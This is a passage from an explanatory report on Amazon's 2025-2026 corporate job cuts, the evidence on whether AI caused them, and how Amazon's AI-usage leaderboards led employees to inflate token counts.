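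Access rights are the most likely weak point, judging by the audit of live apps. The app might show employees only their own balance, yet send a colleague's record to anyone who changes the employee number in the web address. The server has to check the user's permission on every request, because hiding a button does not fix this. Someone should test the check by logging in as an ordinary employee and trying to open a colleague's record. Hosting that is private by default and requires a company login would also prevent the kind of exposure Red Access found.

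Errors matter more when they affect pay or leave. If the app processes 5,000 requests a year and gets 1% wrong, it makes 50 mistakes. Employees doing the job by hand also make mistakes, perhaps more of them, but a program repeats the same mistake for everyone in the same situation, so a wrong formula for part-time staff could affect all of them. Running the app alongside the manual process for a few weeks would expose many such errors, especially if the test cases include part-timers and people who changed jobs mid-year. A person should confirm any result that would refuse leave or reduce pay, and the app should keep a record of its inputs so HR can correct mistakes.

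Someone also needs to maintain the app when leave rules change. SecurityWeek recommends a named owner for every such app and human review of critical functions. One owner may not be enough at Amazon, where people change jobs and layoffs have affected HR too. A second owner would help, as would an expiry date on which the app shuts down unless someone confirms it still works and people still need it.

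## The 30,000 corporate job cuts

Amazon cut roughly 14,000 office jobs in October 2025 and roughly 16,000 in January 2026, or about 4.0% and 4.6% of its 350,000 office staff. These percentages are approximate because the 350,000 figure dates from early 2023, according to GeekWire (2026), and Amazon has hired and laid off office workers since then. The combined 30,000 cuts equal about 1.9% of Amazon's total workforce, which Fortune (2025) put at about 1.56 million.

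Amazon's previous large reduction ran from late 2022 into 2023 and removed at least 27,000 corporate jobs, which Del Rey described as a high-single-digit percentage of the company's office jobs. The newer total is about 11% larger, but it is a record only if its two rounds count as one reduction. There is a good case for counting them together, since the cuts of 2022 and 2023 also came in stages. An editor's note in Maurer's *Amazon to Cut Up to 15% of HR Staff* (2025) gave 30,000 as the possible total when Amazon had announced only the first 14,000. Galetti also told staff in January that many teams had finalised their changes in October, while others "did not complete that work until now".

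### The two memos

In the October memo, Galetti described the cuts as a continuation of earlier efforts to reduce bureaucracy and remove layers of management. She acknowledged that some people might ask why Amazon was cutting jobs while performing well. She answered that the world was changing quickly, largely because of AI, and that Amazon needed to be "organized more leanly". She also wrote, three months before the second round of cuts, that the company expected to keep hiring in key areas in 2026 while finding "additional places we can remove layers".

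The January memo is shorter and repeats the language about layers, ownership and bureaucracy, but does not mention AI. Some employees learned of the cuts on 27 January, the day before the announcement, when Amazon accidentally sent staff an email about them and then withdrew it, according to TechRepublic's *Amazon Plans 2,200 Job Cuts in Washington State*.

### Who lost their jobs

Neither memo breaks the cuts down by unit, and Retail Dive reported that Amazon declined to say how much of the January round fell on its retail operations. The October round affected logistics, payments, video games and cloud computing, according to people familiar with the cuts cited in Bloomberg Government's *Amazon to Cut 14,000 Jobs as Jassy Looks to Ease Bureaucracy* (2025). Human Resources Director, citing Reuters, reported that the January round included jobs in retail, devices and artificial general intelligence,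 the unit working towards AI with broad human-level abilities.

The most detailed evidence comes from layoff notices. US law requires large employers to give advance notice of mass layoffs, and some states publish the job titles. CNBC examined the notices Amazon filed in Washington, New York, New Jersey and California for the October round. They covered more than 4,700 jobs, about a third of that round's worldwide total, and nearly 40% of those jobs were in engineering, according to NDTV.

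Washington, Amazon's home state, accounted for 2,303 of the October cuts. More than 600 were software development engineers and more than 500 had manager-level titles, GeekWire reported. Amazon also cut jobs in recruiting, HR, marketing, advertising and legal. In January it cut another 2,198 jobs in the state, including more than 1,400 in Seattle and more than 600 in Bellevue. Software developers were again the largest group. More than half the January cuts were in the core product and engineering organisations, and few were in legal, tax and advertising sales, where Amazon had cut jobs in October, according to GeekWire's later analysis.

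These figures do not show that engineers fared worse than other office workers. Amazon employs many engineers, so they would probably have been the largest group even if the company had cut every occupation at the same rate. A comparison would require the number of engineers before the cuts, which the notices do not include.

The evidence about managers has a similar weakness, because the cuts also reached well below management. GeekWire pointed to the many "Manager III" and "Senior Manager" titles in January as a sign that Amazon was removing layers of oversight, which fits Galetti's explanation. But CRN's *Amazon Layoffs Hit Software Developers, Engineers, Directors And Managers In Washington* found hundreds of cuts across the three grades of software engineer, including the most junior. It also listed product and program managers, who at many companies don't supervise anyone.

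Washington's 4,501 cuts make up 15% of the 30,000. The Seattle region has more than 50,000 of Amazon's corporate workers, about 14% if the company has 350,000, so the region's share of the cuts was roughly proportionate. Much less is public about the other 85%, especially outside the United States. The Washington figures exclude about 400 people who lost their jobs when Amazon closed its Go and Fresh grocery stores, a separate decision announced the same week as the January round.

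### Cuts within HR

Del Rey reported in October 2025 that PXT had more than 10,000 employees worldwide, including a large recruiting team. The planned cut of up to 15% could therefore have eliminated about 1,500 jobs, or somewhat more. At 15%, PXT would have lost jobs at nearly twice the rate of Amazon's office staff as a whole.

That is the best available figure, but it describes a plan, comes from anonymous sources and predates the cuts by two weeks. Amazon has not published the actual number, and the notices show only that HR was among the areas affected. In October, Amazon cut recruiters and other HR staff in Washington. In January, it cut dozens of administrative workers and assistants there, including some HR assistants. Between the two rounds, it also gave notice to 84 more people in the state, including recruiters, and attributed those cuts to individual business decisions. The cuts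 of 1 December 2026 affected HR again.

Galetti's HR organisation, PXT, which has administered Amazon's large layoffs, was also hit hard in the previous reduction. In late 2022, Amazon offered some PXT employees voluntary departures. Jassy then announced in *Update from CEO Andy Jassy on role eliminations* that the company would eliminate just over 18,000 jobs, most of them in its stores business and PXT.

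### What Amazon offered the people affected

Amazon gave most of the affected US employees 90 days to look for another job inside the company. In other countries, the period depended on local law. Those who did not find or want another role at Amazon were to receive severance pay, help finding work elsewhere and health insurance benefits where applicable. In October, Galetti also said that recruiters would give priority to internal candidates, a promise that does not appear in the January memo.

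The 90 days also served as a notice period. Federal law requires 60 days' notice, and Amazon stated in its Washington filing that it was giving at least 90, according to CRN's *Amazon Layoffs Hit Managers, Software Engineers, Scientists And Recruiters*. The company specified 90 days of full pay and benefits for the 84 people laid off between the large rounds.

Amazon has not published how many people found another job within the company. Under the Washington notices, anyone who secured a transfer before their leaving date would not be laid off. The 30,000 is therefore a count of eliminated roles, and the number of people who left is lower by an unknown amount.

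The timing probably made the search harder. The first departures in Washington from the October cuts were due on 26 January 2026, 90 days after the announcement and two days before Amazon announced the next 16,000 cuts. Other employees had leaving dates as late as 26 May, so some were presumably still looking when the second group started looking too. They were competing for jobs in a shrinking corporate workforce, and some of the recruiters who might have helped them had also lost their jobs.

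Amazon's severance costs give a rough idea of how generous the terms were. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported about $1.8 billion for the October round, or about $129,000 for each of the 14,000 roles. The average would be lower if that sum included money set aside for the January cuts. Spread over all 30,000 roles, it would be $60,000 each. Individual payments could also vary widely, for example between a junior assistant and a director with ten years' service.

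### The smaller rounds that followed

Galetti's statement in January that broad reductions every few months were "not our plan" left room for smaller cuts, and Amazon made several.

In May and early June 2026, Amazon told 57 people in Washington state, 16 of them software engineers, that they would lose their jobs. Most of the business units cut fewer than five people, according to People Matters' *Amazon cuts engineers, senior managers in fresh round of layoffs*. In July, Amazon cut jobs in its artificial general intelligence unit. A notice covering 121 more warehouse and office workers in Washington became public on 31 August, six days after Galetti published her post about coding. *Amazon lays off 121 workers across corporate and fulfillment jobs* (Schlosser, 2026) reports that the largest group was 49 people in one Bellevue building, ranging from entry-level engineers to a vice president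 of legal.

The autumn rounds were larger. Reuters' *Amazon Makes Fresh Job Cuts, Mainly in Retail Division* (2026) put the early October cuts at fewer than 1,000 office jobs. *Amazon to cut nearly 1,000 white-collar jobs across stores division* (Sinkewicz, 2026) reports that they affected employees in the United States, India and the United Kingdom. The cuts of about 250 jobs in devices and services came on 28 October, exactly a year after the first large round. The December round again affected fewer than 1,000 people.

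Counting state notices can make the cuts look more frequent than they were. FOX 13 Seattle described the August notice as the fourth round of layoffs Amazon had announced that year. One round was apparently the grocery closures, and another was the 57 scattered cuts, which needed a notice only because together they passed the state's threshold of 50 people in 30 days. A November notice of 95 jobs in Washington looked like a further round until Amazon confirmed that it was part of the October retail cuts (Bishop, 2026, *Filing*).

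Excluding the July cuts, these later reductions total at most about 2,400 jobs, or 15% of the January round and 0.7% of the 350,000 office staff. The total could be somewhat higher because many small cuts outside Washington would never appear in a public notice.

Each later round affected only a few units, so none contradicts Galetti's statement about *broad* reductions. The October retail round comes closest to a broad reduction because it reached three countries, but it was less than a sixteenth the size of January's.

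But the statement offered little protection to people in units that Amazon cut repeatedly. An employee in the devices unit who kept their job through the October 2025 and January 2026 rounds faced another in October 2026. Another company-wide reduction in early 2027 would be much harder to reconcile with the memo, particularly if more followed at similar intervals.

### Hiring in the same period

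In both memos, Amazon promised to keep hiring in areas it considers important, but it gave no numbers. Without a current corporate headcount, outsiders cannot tell how far new hires have offset the cuts. Changes in the total workforce don't help much, because changes in warehouse staffing can easily obscure those in the offices. Amazon's seasonal hiring for the 2025 holidays alone was more than eight times the number of office jobs it cut.

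In October 2026, Amazon promised 30,000 entry-level jobs in the UK by 2030. That matches the number of corporate cuts, but the two are not equivalent. Amazon made the cuts worldwide within about three months, while the UK hiring is spread over roughly four years, or about 7,000 jobs a year. Some of the recruits may also replace people who leave, so the hiring could add fewer than 30,000 jobs.

The jobs would also mostly suit different people. Amazon's cuts included some junior posts, but also many experienced engineers, managers and directors. A laid-off engineering manager in Seattle would need permission to work in Britain, and would probably have to take a large cut in pay and seniority for an entry-level job there. The promise could help young people in the UK find their first job, but it does very little for most of the people Amazon laid off.

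## Whether AI caused the cuts

Amazon forecast in June 2025 that AI would shrink its office workforce. By the end of January 2026 it had cut about 30,000 office jobs in two rounds, and it has denied that AI was the main reason. AI probably did little of the work of the people who lost their jobs. Amazon's expectations of AI and its spending on it may well have added to the pressure to cut, but no public evidence shows by how much.

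### What Amazon has said

Jassy made the forecast in a memo to employees, posted on Amazon's site. He wrote that some existing jobs would need fewer people and other kinds of work would need more. He said the net effect was hard to know, but he expected the corporate workforce to shrink over the next few years as AI made the company more efficient. Amazon had already rebuilt its customer service chatbot with generative AI and given sellers a tool for creating product pages. Jassy also promised AI agents for every business unit and for general and administrative functions, a category that normally includes HR, finance and legal.

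In her October 2025 memo, Galetti argued that AI lets companies innovate much faster, so Amazon needs fewer layers to keep up. She did not write that AI had taken over anyone's work. She mentioned "efficiency gains" only when looking ahead to 2026, and there she referred back to Jassy's earlier remarks.

An Amazon spokesperson then said that AI was not the reason for the vast majority of the cuts, The Daily Beast reported. If "vast majority" means 90%, AI could still have been the reason for up to 1,400 of the 14,000 cuts. Amazon has not said which jobs, if any, it cut because of AI.

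Two days after the memo, Jassy gave a fuller explanation when an analyst asked about headcount on an earnings call. Axios' *Amazon CEO says layoffs aren't about AI* (2025) quotes him describing the cuts as "not really financially driven" and "not even really AI-driven, not right now, at least". He said the reason was culture, because a company that grows so fast for several years ends up with many more people and layers. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *CEO Andy Jassy says Amazon’s 14,000 layoffs weren’t about cutting costs*, took this to mean only a cultural mismatch, but "not right now, at least" left open the possibility that the June forecast would come true.

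In the January 2026 memo, Galetti again said the cuts were meant to reduce layers, increase ownership and remove bureaucracy. She did not mention AI directly, but she referred to "a world that's changing faster than ever", a phrase similar to the one that had introduced AI in October.

By December 2026, Amazon was attributing its latest cuts to team structure and priorities. Grace L. (2026), in *Amazon Layoffs Hit Hundreds as Company Says AI Isn't to Blame*, says the company denied outright that AI was to blame, but the statement quoted in the article does not mention AI. EconoTimes is more careful, reporting only that Amazon has not said AI directly caused the cuts.

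These statements are consistent, since a company can expect AI to shrink its workforce later while cutting jobs for other reasons now. None of them makes clear whether the reduction Jassy forecast has begun.

"Caused by AI" can also mean that AI already does the work, that managers expect it soon will, or that a company is cutting its wage bill to help pay for data centres and chips. Each of these explanations would leave different evidence.

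### Whether AI was already doing the work

The best evidence that AI caused the cuts would be a measurement of the work it had taken over. Suppose 100 people answer 10,000 questions from sellers each week, and a chatbot starts to resolve 3,000 of them. At the same pace, 70 people can answer the rest. If Amazon then cut 30 jobs and hired no contractors to replace them, AI would be the obvious cause.

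Oracle, the cloud computing company, has come closer to attributing job cuts to AI. Tech.co's *These Companies Have Already Replaced Workers with AI in 2025 and 2026* quotes Oracle's latest annual report as saying that deploying AI has "resulted" in workforce reductions. Oracle let about 21,000 employees go in a year, though the quoted statement does not attribute all of those cuts to AI.

Amazon has published nothing similar, so the main evidence is the list of jobs it cut. Software engineers were the largest group cut in Washington state, and coding is one of the things AI does best, but Amazon had many engineers to begin with. It also cut directors and managers, whose jobs AI was much less able to do in 2025. In July 2026, it cut jobs in its own artificial general intelligence unit. *Amazon lays off staff in artificial general intelligence unit* (Tilo, 2026) reports that Amazon explained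 these cuts as a focus on the initiatives that "matter most" for customers.

The timing is another reason for doubt. In the METR trial described earlier, which ended four months before the first large round of cuts, experienced developers took longer with AI than without it. The trial was small and tools improved during 2025, but it seems unlikely that AI could have replaced thousands of Amazon engineers by October.

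The case is stronger for the retail cuts of October 2026. Bishop lists customer service and seller support among the teams affected, and Jassy had described working AI tools in both areas 16 months earlier. Amazon has not published how many requests the tools handle or how many people worked on those teams, so the link is still only plausible.

Layoff notices in New York are a more direct test. Since March 2025, the state's mass layoff notice form has included a box for employers to tick if "technological innovation or automation" contributed. Employers who tick it must name the technology, according to National Law Review. GovTech's *How many companies in N.Y. have reported replacing employees with AI?* reports that in nearly a year, 162 employers filed more than 750 notices affecting almost 28,300 employees, and none cited AI. Amazon was among the companies that left the box blank, according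 to HR Grapevine's *NYC labor data reveals zero cases of AI-driven layoffs* (2026).

Amazon's answer is some evidence, though weak, against the idea that AI had already replaced its New York staff, because a state agency had asked the company directly. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer interviewed by Giella (2026) in *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*, says "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox" until employers have clear guidance on what counts and whether they must answer.

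The box on the form also covers automation, which is only one way AI can lead to job cuts. A company could probably leave the box blank in good faith if it cut jobs because it expected better AI next year, or because it wanted the money for data centres.

### Whether managers expected AI to do it soon

A company that cuts jobs in anticipation of AI would base its planned staffing levels on expected savings. It would cut teams before they had working AI tools, and might have to rehire if the tools fell short.

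Amazon's plans are not public, but Jassy's memo is unusually good evidence of what its leaders expected, because he had the authority to act on his own forecast. He also asked employees to work out "how to get more done with scrappier teams". The first large round of cuts followed about four months later. In a memo that day, Galetti linked the reductions planned for 2026 to Jassy's remarks.

The cuts to recruiters also fit this explanation, since a company that expects to employ fewer people needs fewer recruiters. But that would be true whatever the reason for hiring less, so the cuts are stronger evidence about Amazon's hiring plans than about AI.

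The main difficulty is that a forecast for "the next few years" does not require layoffs now. If 10% of office staff leave each year, a company with 350,000 of them can cut 35,000 jobs in a year by not replacing those who leave. This would avoid severance pay and much of the bad publicity. But the company could not choose which jobs it lost, as it can with layoffs, and its best engineers might leave first.

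Expectations of AI therefore probably influenced how many jobs Amazon was willing to cut, but they do not fully explain the hurry. If Jassy's answer on the earnings call was complete, they were not a main reason for the October 2025 round.

### Whether wages made room for data centres

AI can lead to job cuts even if it can't do any of the work, because a company that spends heavily on data centres and chips may try to save on wages. The best evidence of this would be budgets that shift money from wages to AI, or executives who admit to doing so. Microsoft has named rising AI investment as one reason for its own cuts, according to Grace L., while Amazon has rejected that explanation.

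Verdict, a business news site, puts Amazon's planned capital expenditure for 2025 at up to $118 billion. Capital expenditure is spending on things that last for years, so the total includes warehouses as well as data centres. Amazon's profit in 2024 was $59.2 billion, according to *The Big Tech Oligarchs War Against Workers* (2025), a report from Senator Sanders's office that is strongly critical of the company. Verdict argues that Amazon's profits fall far short of the investment it needs for AI, so it must keep borrowing, and that executives and investors see layoffs as a way to keep its finances healthy enough to borrow.

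Amazon does not publish what the 30,000 jobs cost, but a range of assumptions gives a sense of scale. The cost per job here includes pay, shares, benefits and office space:

| Assumed yearly cost per job | Yearly saving from 30,000 jobs | Share of $118 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $150,000 | $4.5 billion | 4% |
| $250,000 | $7.5 billion | 6% |
| $350,000 | $10.5 billion | 9% |

Under any of these assumptions, the savings from the cuts pay for only a small part of the construction. Severance reduces those savings in the first year.

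The saving looks larger when compared with the spending's effect on annual profit, which many investors watch. Accounting rules spread the cost of a building or a chip over the years it is used. If Amazon spread the $118 billion evenly over ten years, it would subtract $11.8 billion from profit each year. Saving $7.5 billion on wages would offset nearly two-thirds of that. Each further year of construction adds another charge, so the cuts could reduce the effect on profit for a while but not cancel it.

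Investors were also pressing for savings. Michigan Public (2025) reported "intense pressure" on Amazon to tighten its finances after disappointing AI results in July, with growth behind Microsoft and other rivals. Galetti wrote in October that the cuts would help with "shifting resources" towards the company's "biggest bets". She did not name the bets, but AI was among Amazon's biggest. On the call on which he denied a financial motive, Jassy said that Amazon's cloud business had doubled its power capacity since 2022 and would double it again by 2027, according to CRN's *Amazon CEO Explains Layoffs, Buying ‘A Lot Of Nvidia,’ AI Chip Innovation*.

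However, Amazon could probably have afforded to keep the 30,000 people and still build the data centres. Gizmodo reported that its sales rose 13% to $180.2 billion in the third quarter of 2025, and that its cloud business grew 20%.

Of the three ways AI could have led to the cuts, the need to fund AI spending best fits their breadth, because saving on a lawyer's salary frees as much money as the same saving on an engineer's. It also fits the cuts in Amazon's AI unit, because most data-centre spending goes on buildings and equipment rather than salaries. But ordinary cost control can also produce broad cuts, so the pattern alone cannot show that AI spending was the motive.

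### Explanations that do not need AI

Amazon grew rapidly during the pandemic. Entrepreneur's *Amazon CEO Reveals the Real Reason Behind the Company’s 14,000 Job Cuts* puts its workforce at 798,000 in 2019 and 1.5 million in June 2025. Most of the new jobs were presumably in warehouses and delivery, but Amazon also hired many office workers. When demand slowed, it began its previous large round of cuts in late 2022. Generative AI could have replaced very few of the people who lost their jobs then, so Amazon has already shown that it will cut tens of thousands of office jobs for other reasons. Other technology companies also hired heavily during the pandemic, and Axios found that the effects of that hiring lasted into 2025. That could explain why so many engineers lost their jobs.

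The delay weakens this explanation, since Amazon had nearly three years before October 2025 to correct its pandemic hiring. But a company can cut headcount quickly and still keep the management structure it built when it was growing.

That is Amazon's own explanation, and the possible savings are substantial. An organisation with 1,000 employees who supervise nobody needs about 250 managers if each manager has five direct reports: 200 for the employees, 40 for those managers and about ten above them. If each manager has eight, it needs about 143. The total workforce falls from 1,250 to 1,143, or by 8.6%, without losing anyone who does the underlying work. By coincidence, 8.6% is also roughly the share of office jobs that Amazon cut.

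Galetti traced this effort to a note Jassy had sent the year before, so it began before Jassy's forecast about AI. Amazon did not invent the reason in October to avoid talking about AI. But removing managers cannot account for all the cuts, since only a little over a fifth of the jobs cut in Washington in October had manager-level titles.

Cost control explains the rest more easily. A profitable company has the same reason as a struggling one to stop paying for work it doesn't need, and good results make severance easier to afford. Jassy's denial of a financial motive is hard to accept in full, because removing layers saves money whether or not that is the aim. Amazon's shares rose 13% in after-hours trading on the day of the earnings call, but the company had just published strong results and had announced the cuts two days earlier, so the rise is poor evidence that investors welcomed the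 layoffs.

Pandemic growth, the management layers it left behind, and ordinary cost control are the most likely main causes of the October 2025 cuts. They fit what Amazon did before it had useful AI, and the company has described the problem in much the same way since 2024. The January round appears to have completed the same plan, so it probably had the same causes. This explanation is less certain for the autumn 2026 cuts, because AI had improved considerably by then.

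### AI washing and its opposite

Critics call it AI washing when a company blames AI for job cuts that have other causes. Crediting AI with making the company more efficient suggests that it is ahead of its rivals, and spares it from admitting that it managed badly by hiring too many people. Plumb, a laid-off employee who had worked at Amazon for eight years, told the Daily Herald that a bloated company could cut staff and attribute the cuts to AI, and "now you've got a value story".

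The charge that companies attribute layoffs to AI to impress Wall Street does not fit Amazon well. Jassy did promise savings from AI in his June memo, and Galetti praised the technology in the October memo announcing the layoffs. But within days the company told both reporters and investors that AI was not the main reason for the cuts, which it would hardly have done if it were trying to impress Wall Street.

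Other employers are more willing to blame AI. Challenger, Gray and Christmas, a firm that tracks announced job cuts, counted 142,393 US cuts attributed to AI in the first eleven months of 2026, up from 54,694 in the same period of 2025. Giella reports that this was 21% of all the cuts the firm counted. Because employers supply the attributions, the count includes any AI washing. In New York's notices, employers listed none of the 28,300 workers under the automation box. The employers and periods differ, but the contrast suggests that what companies say about AI depends partly on who is asking.

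Companies may also understate AI's part. Bloomberg Government's *AI's Power to Replace Workers Faces New Scrutiny, Starting in NY* (2025) identified employers' reluctance to admit it as an obstacle to the New York policy before the state had added the box. An admission can attract attention from lawmakers and unions, and it gives the remaining employees a reason to avoid the tools. At Amazon, it would also contradict Galetti, who has told staff that AI expands what people can do and does not replace them. But Amazon sells AI tools, and evidence that they had replaced some of its own staff might help it sell them. For Amazon, understatement is a more realistic worry than overstatement, but there is no direct evidence of either.

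Newer laws may produce better evidence. Connecticut has required layoff notices to address AI since October 2026, and California will do so from July 2027. California's law applies when AI or other automated technology causes a mass layoff, according to Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)*. Like New York's, that wording may miss cuts made to pay for AI. The law also leaves existing penalties unchanged. Washington, where Amazon has its headquarters, is not among the three states Giella lists. A bill in New York would go further and require private employers to report how AI affects their workforce, but the governor had not signed it by late August, according to the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026).

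### Research on AI and white-collar jobs

The largest recent estimate comes from *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026), a November report from the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a group that includes Amazon. It estimates that US white-collar employment is 1.5 million jobs below its pre-pandemic trend. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The report attributes the gap to a lack of hiring rather than layoffs, and names AI as a possible cause.

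This method measures how many jobs are missing but doesn't identify the cause. The gap includes the effects of anything that changed after the pandemic, including higher interest rates and the correction after the hiring boom. The decline also starts only five months after the release of ChatGPT, when few employers could have replaced staff with AI. AI may explain much more of the later part of the gap than the earlier part.

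Studies that compare workers more and less exposed to AI can separate its effects from those of the wider economy somewhat better. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, examines new graduates by college major. Among graduates in the majors most exposed to AI, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13%, partly because graduates moved into lower-paying sectors. Palmer (2026), in *AI Created Recession-Like Job Market for Some New Grads*, compares the effect, especially on computer science majors, to that of graduating into a major recession.

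But computer science is also the field most affected by the technology companies' hiring boom and its end. Hill (2026), in *A Clearer Picture of AI and the College Job Market*, concludes that the new research strengthens the evidence for AI's role but doesn't rule out the end of the boom as an explanation.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen addressed part of this problem in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), using records from the largest US payroll company. Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 13% relative to less exposed ones, even after the researchers allowed for shocks that hit a whole company at once. Older workers in the same occupations saw no such fall. This comparison would largely remove the effect of a company hiring too many people and then cutting back everywhere, but not the effect of cuts that fell mainly on junior programmers.

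Other research finds that AI has had little effect on people who already have jobs. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York surveyed firms in New York and northern New Jersey and reported on the bank's blog, Liberty Street Economics, that AI use had risen notably but very few firms had laid anyone off because of it. Firms were more likely to retrain existing employees than to lay them off. Some had scaled back hiring, however, and firms expected both layoffs and hiring cuts to increase, especially for workers with degrees. The survey has the same weakness as the New York notices because it relies on employers' own accounts, though firms had less reason to worry about their survey answers.

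Humlum and Vestergaard avoided that weakness in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025). They surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations in Denmark and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. Chatbots had no significant effect on either, and the results ruled out average effects larger than 1%. The study is good evidence about early chatbots, but its surveys date from 2023 and 2024, before agents were in wide use, so it is weak evidence about late 2026.

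These findings conflict less than they appear to, because the studies that find harm mostly find it among people trying to enter white-collar work, while the reassuring ones mostly look at people who already have jobs. By late 2026, AI was probably reducing hiring for some junior office jobs in the US, but the evidence that it has caused mass layoffs is much weaker.

### What national data can show about Amazon

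Amazon's large rounds of job cuts do not closely match the national pattern, because they were layoffs and removed experienced engineers and managers as well as junior staff. Even if all 30,000 jobs had been in the US, they would equal only 2% of the 1.5 million missing jobs. If AI has affected Amazon in the way the research suggests, the effect would mainly be vacancies it never advertised, which do not appear in layoff notices.

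National figures also don't show AI's effect at any one company. If AI caused a third of the missing jobs, it might have caused nearly all of them at some employers and none at others. For the same reason, Challenger's 21% does not mean that AI caused about 6,000 of Amazon's 30,000 cuts.

Federal statistics are unlikely to show whether AI caused Amazon's cuts, because agencies generally publish totals for industries, occupations and regions and keep individual employers' answers confidential. *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence* (Monroe, 2026) describes the government data on AI.

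Amazon could answer much of this question from its own records by comparing teams that adopted AI early with similar teams that adopted it late, and checking which lost more jobs for the same amount of work. If the early adopters cut no more than the others, AI was probably not doing the work of the people who left. The comparison would miss jobs cut to pay for data centres, since those savings could come from any team. Only the company's budgets and planning documents could show whether jobs were cut for that reason.

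## How Amazon measured its employees' use of AI

Amazon's software developers were under more pressure to use AI than the people in Galetti's August post, who used it because they wanted to. She built a calendar app in her own time, and her staff entered a contest. By February 2026 the company wanted more than 80% of its developers to use AI tools every week, and that spring an internal leaderboard ranked employees by how much they used them. Some employees ran AI agents on pointless tasks to raise their rank. Amazon closed the leaderboard on 29 May but still counts AI use. In October its engineering leaders called the metrics "deeply flawed" and told engineers that it was appropriate to use them with care.

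### The target and the leaderboard

In February, Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* described the 80% target and reported that Amazon's leadership was closely tracking how many employees had adopted Kiro. Human Resources Director's *Amazon’s failed AI token leaderboard shows risk of volume over value* (2026) dates the target to May, but that is probably when it became widely known.

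The Decoder's *"Tokenmaxxing" spreads at Amazon as employees game internal AI leaderboards* reports that Amazon began tracking token consumption on internal leaderboards earlier in 2026. Tokens are the small units of text that models read and write, and AI companies use them to count and bill usage. Tracking them measured how much AI employees used, rather than whether they used it at all. The best-known leaderboard was KiroRank, which scored staff on their activity in Kiro, according to Human Resources Director's *Amazon shuts down AI leaderboard after 'tokenmaxxing'*.

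Amazon's spokesperson said that employees had created KiroRank as a beta project and that it was never a formal or approved tool (Tech Newsday, *Amazon shuts down internal AI leaderboard*). Amazon also said that only some employees used it (Lichtenberg, 2026, *We may be flying blind*).

Employees called inflating their scores "tokenmaxxing". Some did it with MeshClaw, an in-house tool for creating AI agents that can start code deployments, sort email and use the chat app Slack. An agent keeps working while its owner does something else, so raising a score took very little effort. Amazon had begun deploying MeshClaw widely only a few weeks earlier, according to Ars Technica's *Amazon employees are "tokenmaxxing" due to pressure to use AI tools* (2026).

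At least one employee treated this as a game, telling Tech Newsday's source that maximising their throughput was "the most fun I've had at work". Tom's Hardware quotes another who described "so much pressure to use these tools" and a third who complained of "perverse incentives". Several employees admitted to 404 Media that they had cheated, and one said they did so after management told them they weren't using AI enough.

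Amazon says it does not require teams to use AI or treat an employee's usage as a performance metric, and that it monitors tokens to understand costs and efficiency. Its formal review process fits that account, because Amazon asks employees for results. Angelo (2026), in *Amazon demands proof of productivity from employees, asking for list of accomplishments*, reports that corporate staff had to list three to five accomplishments with specific examples.

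Multiple employees still believed that managers were watching the numbers. No public evidence shows that a token count changed anyone's rating or influenced who lost their job. But a manager can form an opinion from a number that isn't part of the formal review, and the employee who spoke to 404 Media had apparently met one who did. Amazon had also just cut 30,000 office jobs, so employees probably trusted its assurances less than they would have a year earlier.

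Amazon's official reason for closing the leaderboard was that it had accomplished its goal of encouraging people to use AI, according to 404 Media, but employees who spoke to the outlet suspected that the real reasons were cheating and cost. Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge of Amazon's e-commerce technology, told staff that the tool had been created with "good intentions". He also said, as quoted in *Amazon Shuts Down AI Leaderboard After Employee ‘Tokenmaxxing’* (2026), "Please don't use AI just for the sake of using AI."

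All of these reasons could be true at once. But the announcement is hard to reconcile with the description of KiroRank as an unapproved side project, since it credits the leaderboard with a goal that the company shared. Treadwell's remark also suggests that the cheating mattered, because the remark would have been largely unnecessary if the leaderboard had simply served its purpose.

### Why the scores stopped meaning much

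In this invented example, two engineers, Ana and Ben, each use an AI agent to fix the same bug, a wrong delivery date on a checkout page. An agent works in steps, and at each step the model reprocesses its whole input, including files it has already read. Ana directs her agent to the two relevant files. Ben gives his a large part of the codebase, and it searches for longer before finding the problem.

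| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per step | 20,000 | 100,000 |
| Steps | 25 | 50 |
| Total tokens | 500,000 | 5,000,000 |
| Cost at $4 per million tokens | $2 | $20 |
| Bugs fixed | 1 | 1 |

Ana's and Ben's fixes are identical, but Ben's cost the company $18 more. A leaderboard that ranks engineers by tokens still gives him ten times her score. If 10,000 engineers each wasted $18 every working day, it would cost the company about $45 million a year.

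Even so, the token count is somewhat useful before anyone cares about the ranking. An engineer with almost no tokens probably hasn't tried the tools, and a manager might want to know that. Once the ranking starts to matter, Ana notices that she is near the bottom and has an agent summarise old emails overnight. This uses another 4.5 million tokens, so she and Ben both show 5 million. Their manager can no longer use the count to tell Ana's careful work from Ben's careless work, or either of them from a colleague who used 5 million tokens to build something large and valuable.

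*That doesn't sound very healthy* (Roytburg, 2026) connects Amazon's experience to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being reliable once people treat it as a target. This happens faster when people can easily raise the number without doing more of what it is meant to measure. Token use is close to the worst case, because an agent can use tokens unattended and the employer pays for them.

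The 80% target is less wasteful. If one use a week is enough to count, a reluctant developer can meet it with a single trivial question and gains nothing by asking more. But the target is also not very informative, because that developer counts the same as one who works with agents all day.

Gil Luria, an analyst at the brokerage D.A. Davidson, criticised the reported behaviour at Amazon but also told Roytburg that most people will not change how they work without an incentive. A company that had spent heavily on AI tools might reasonably have offered one to get its staff to at least try them. Ranking staff by volume of use was a poor choice of incentive, because it kept rewarding extra use long after people had learned what the tools could do.

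Meta also had a leaderboard, called "Claudeonomics", which an employee built. It ranked about 85,000 workers, who together used more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days. That is about 700 million tokens each, or roughly the text of 5,000 novels. Nobody reads or writes that much in a month, so agents working on their own must have processed most of it. Meta's leaderboard also came down, after The Information reported on it.

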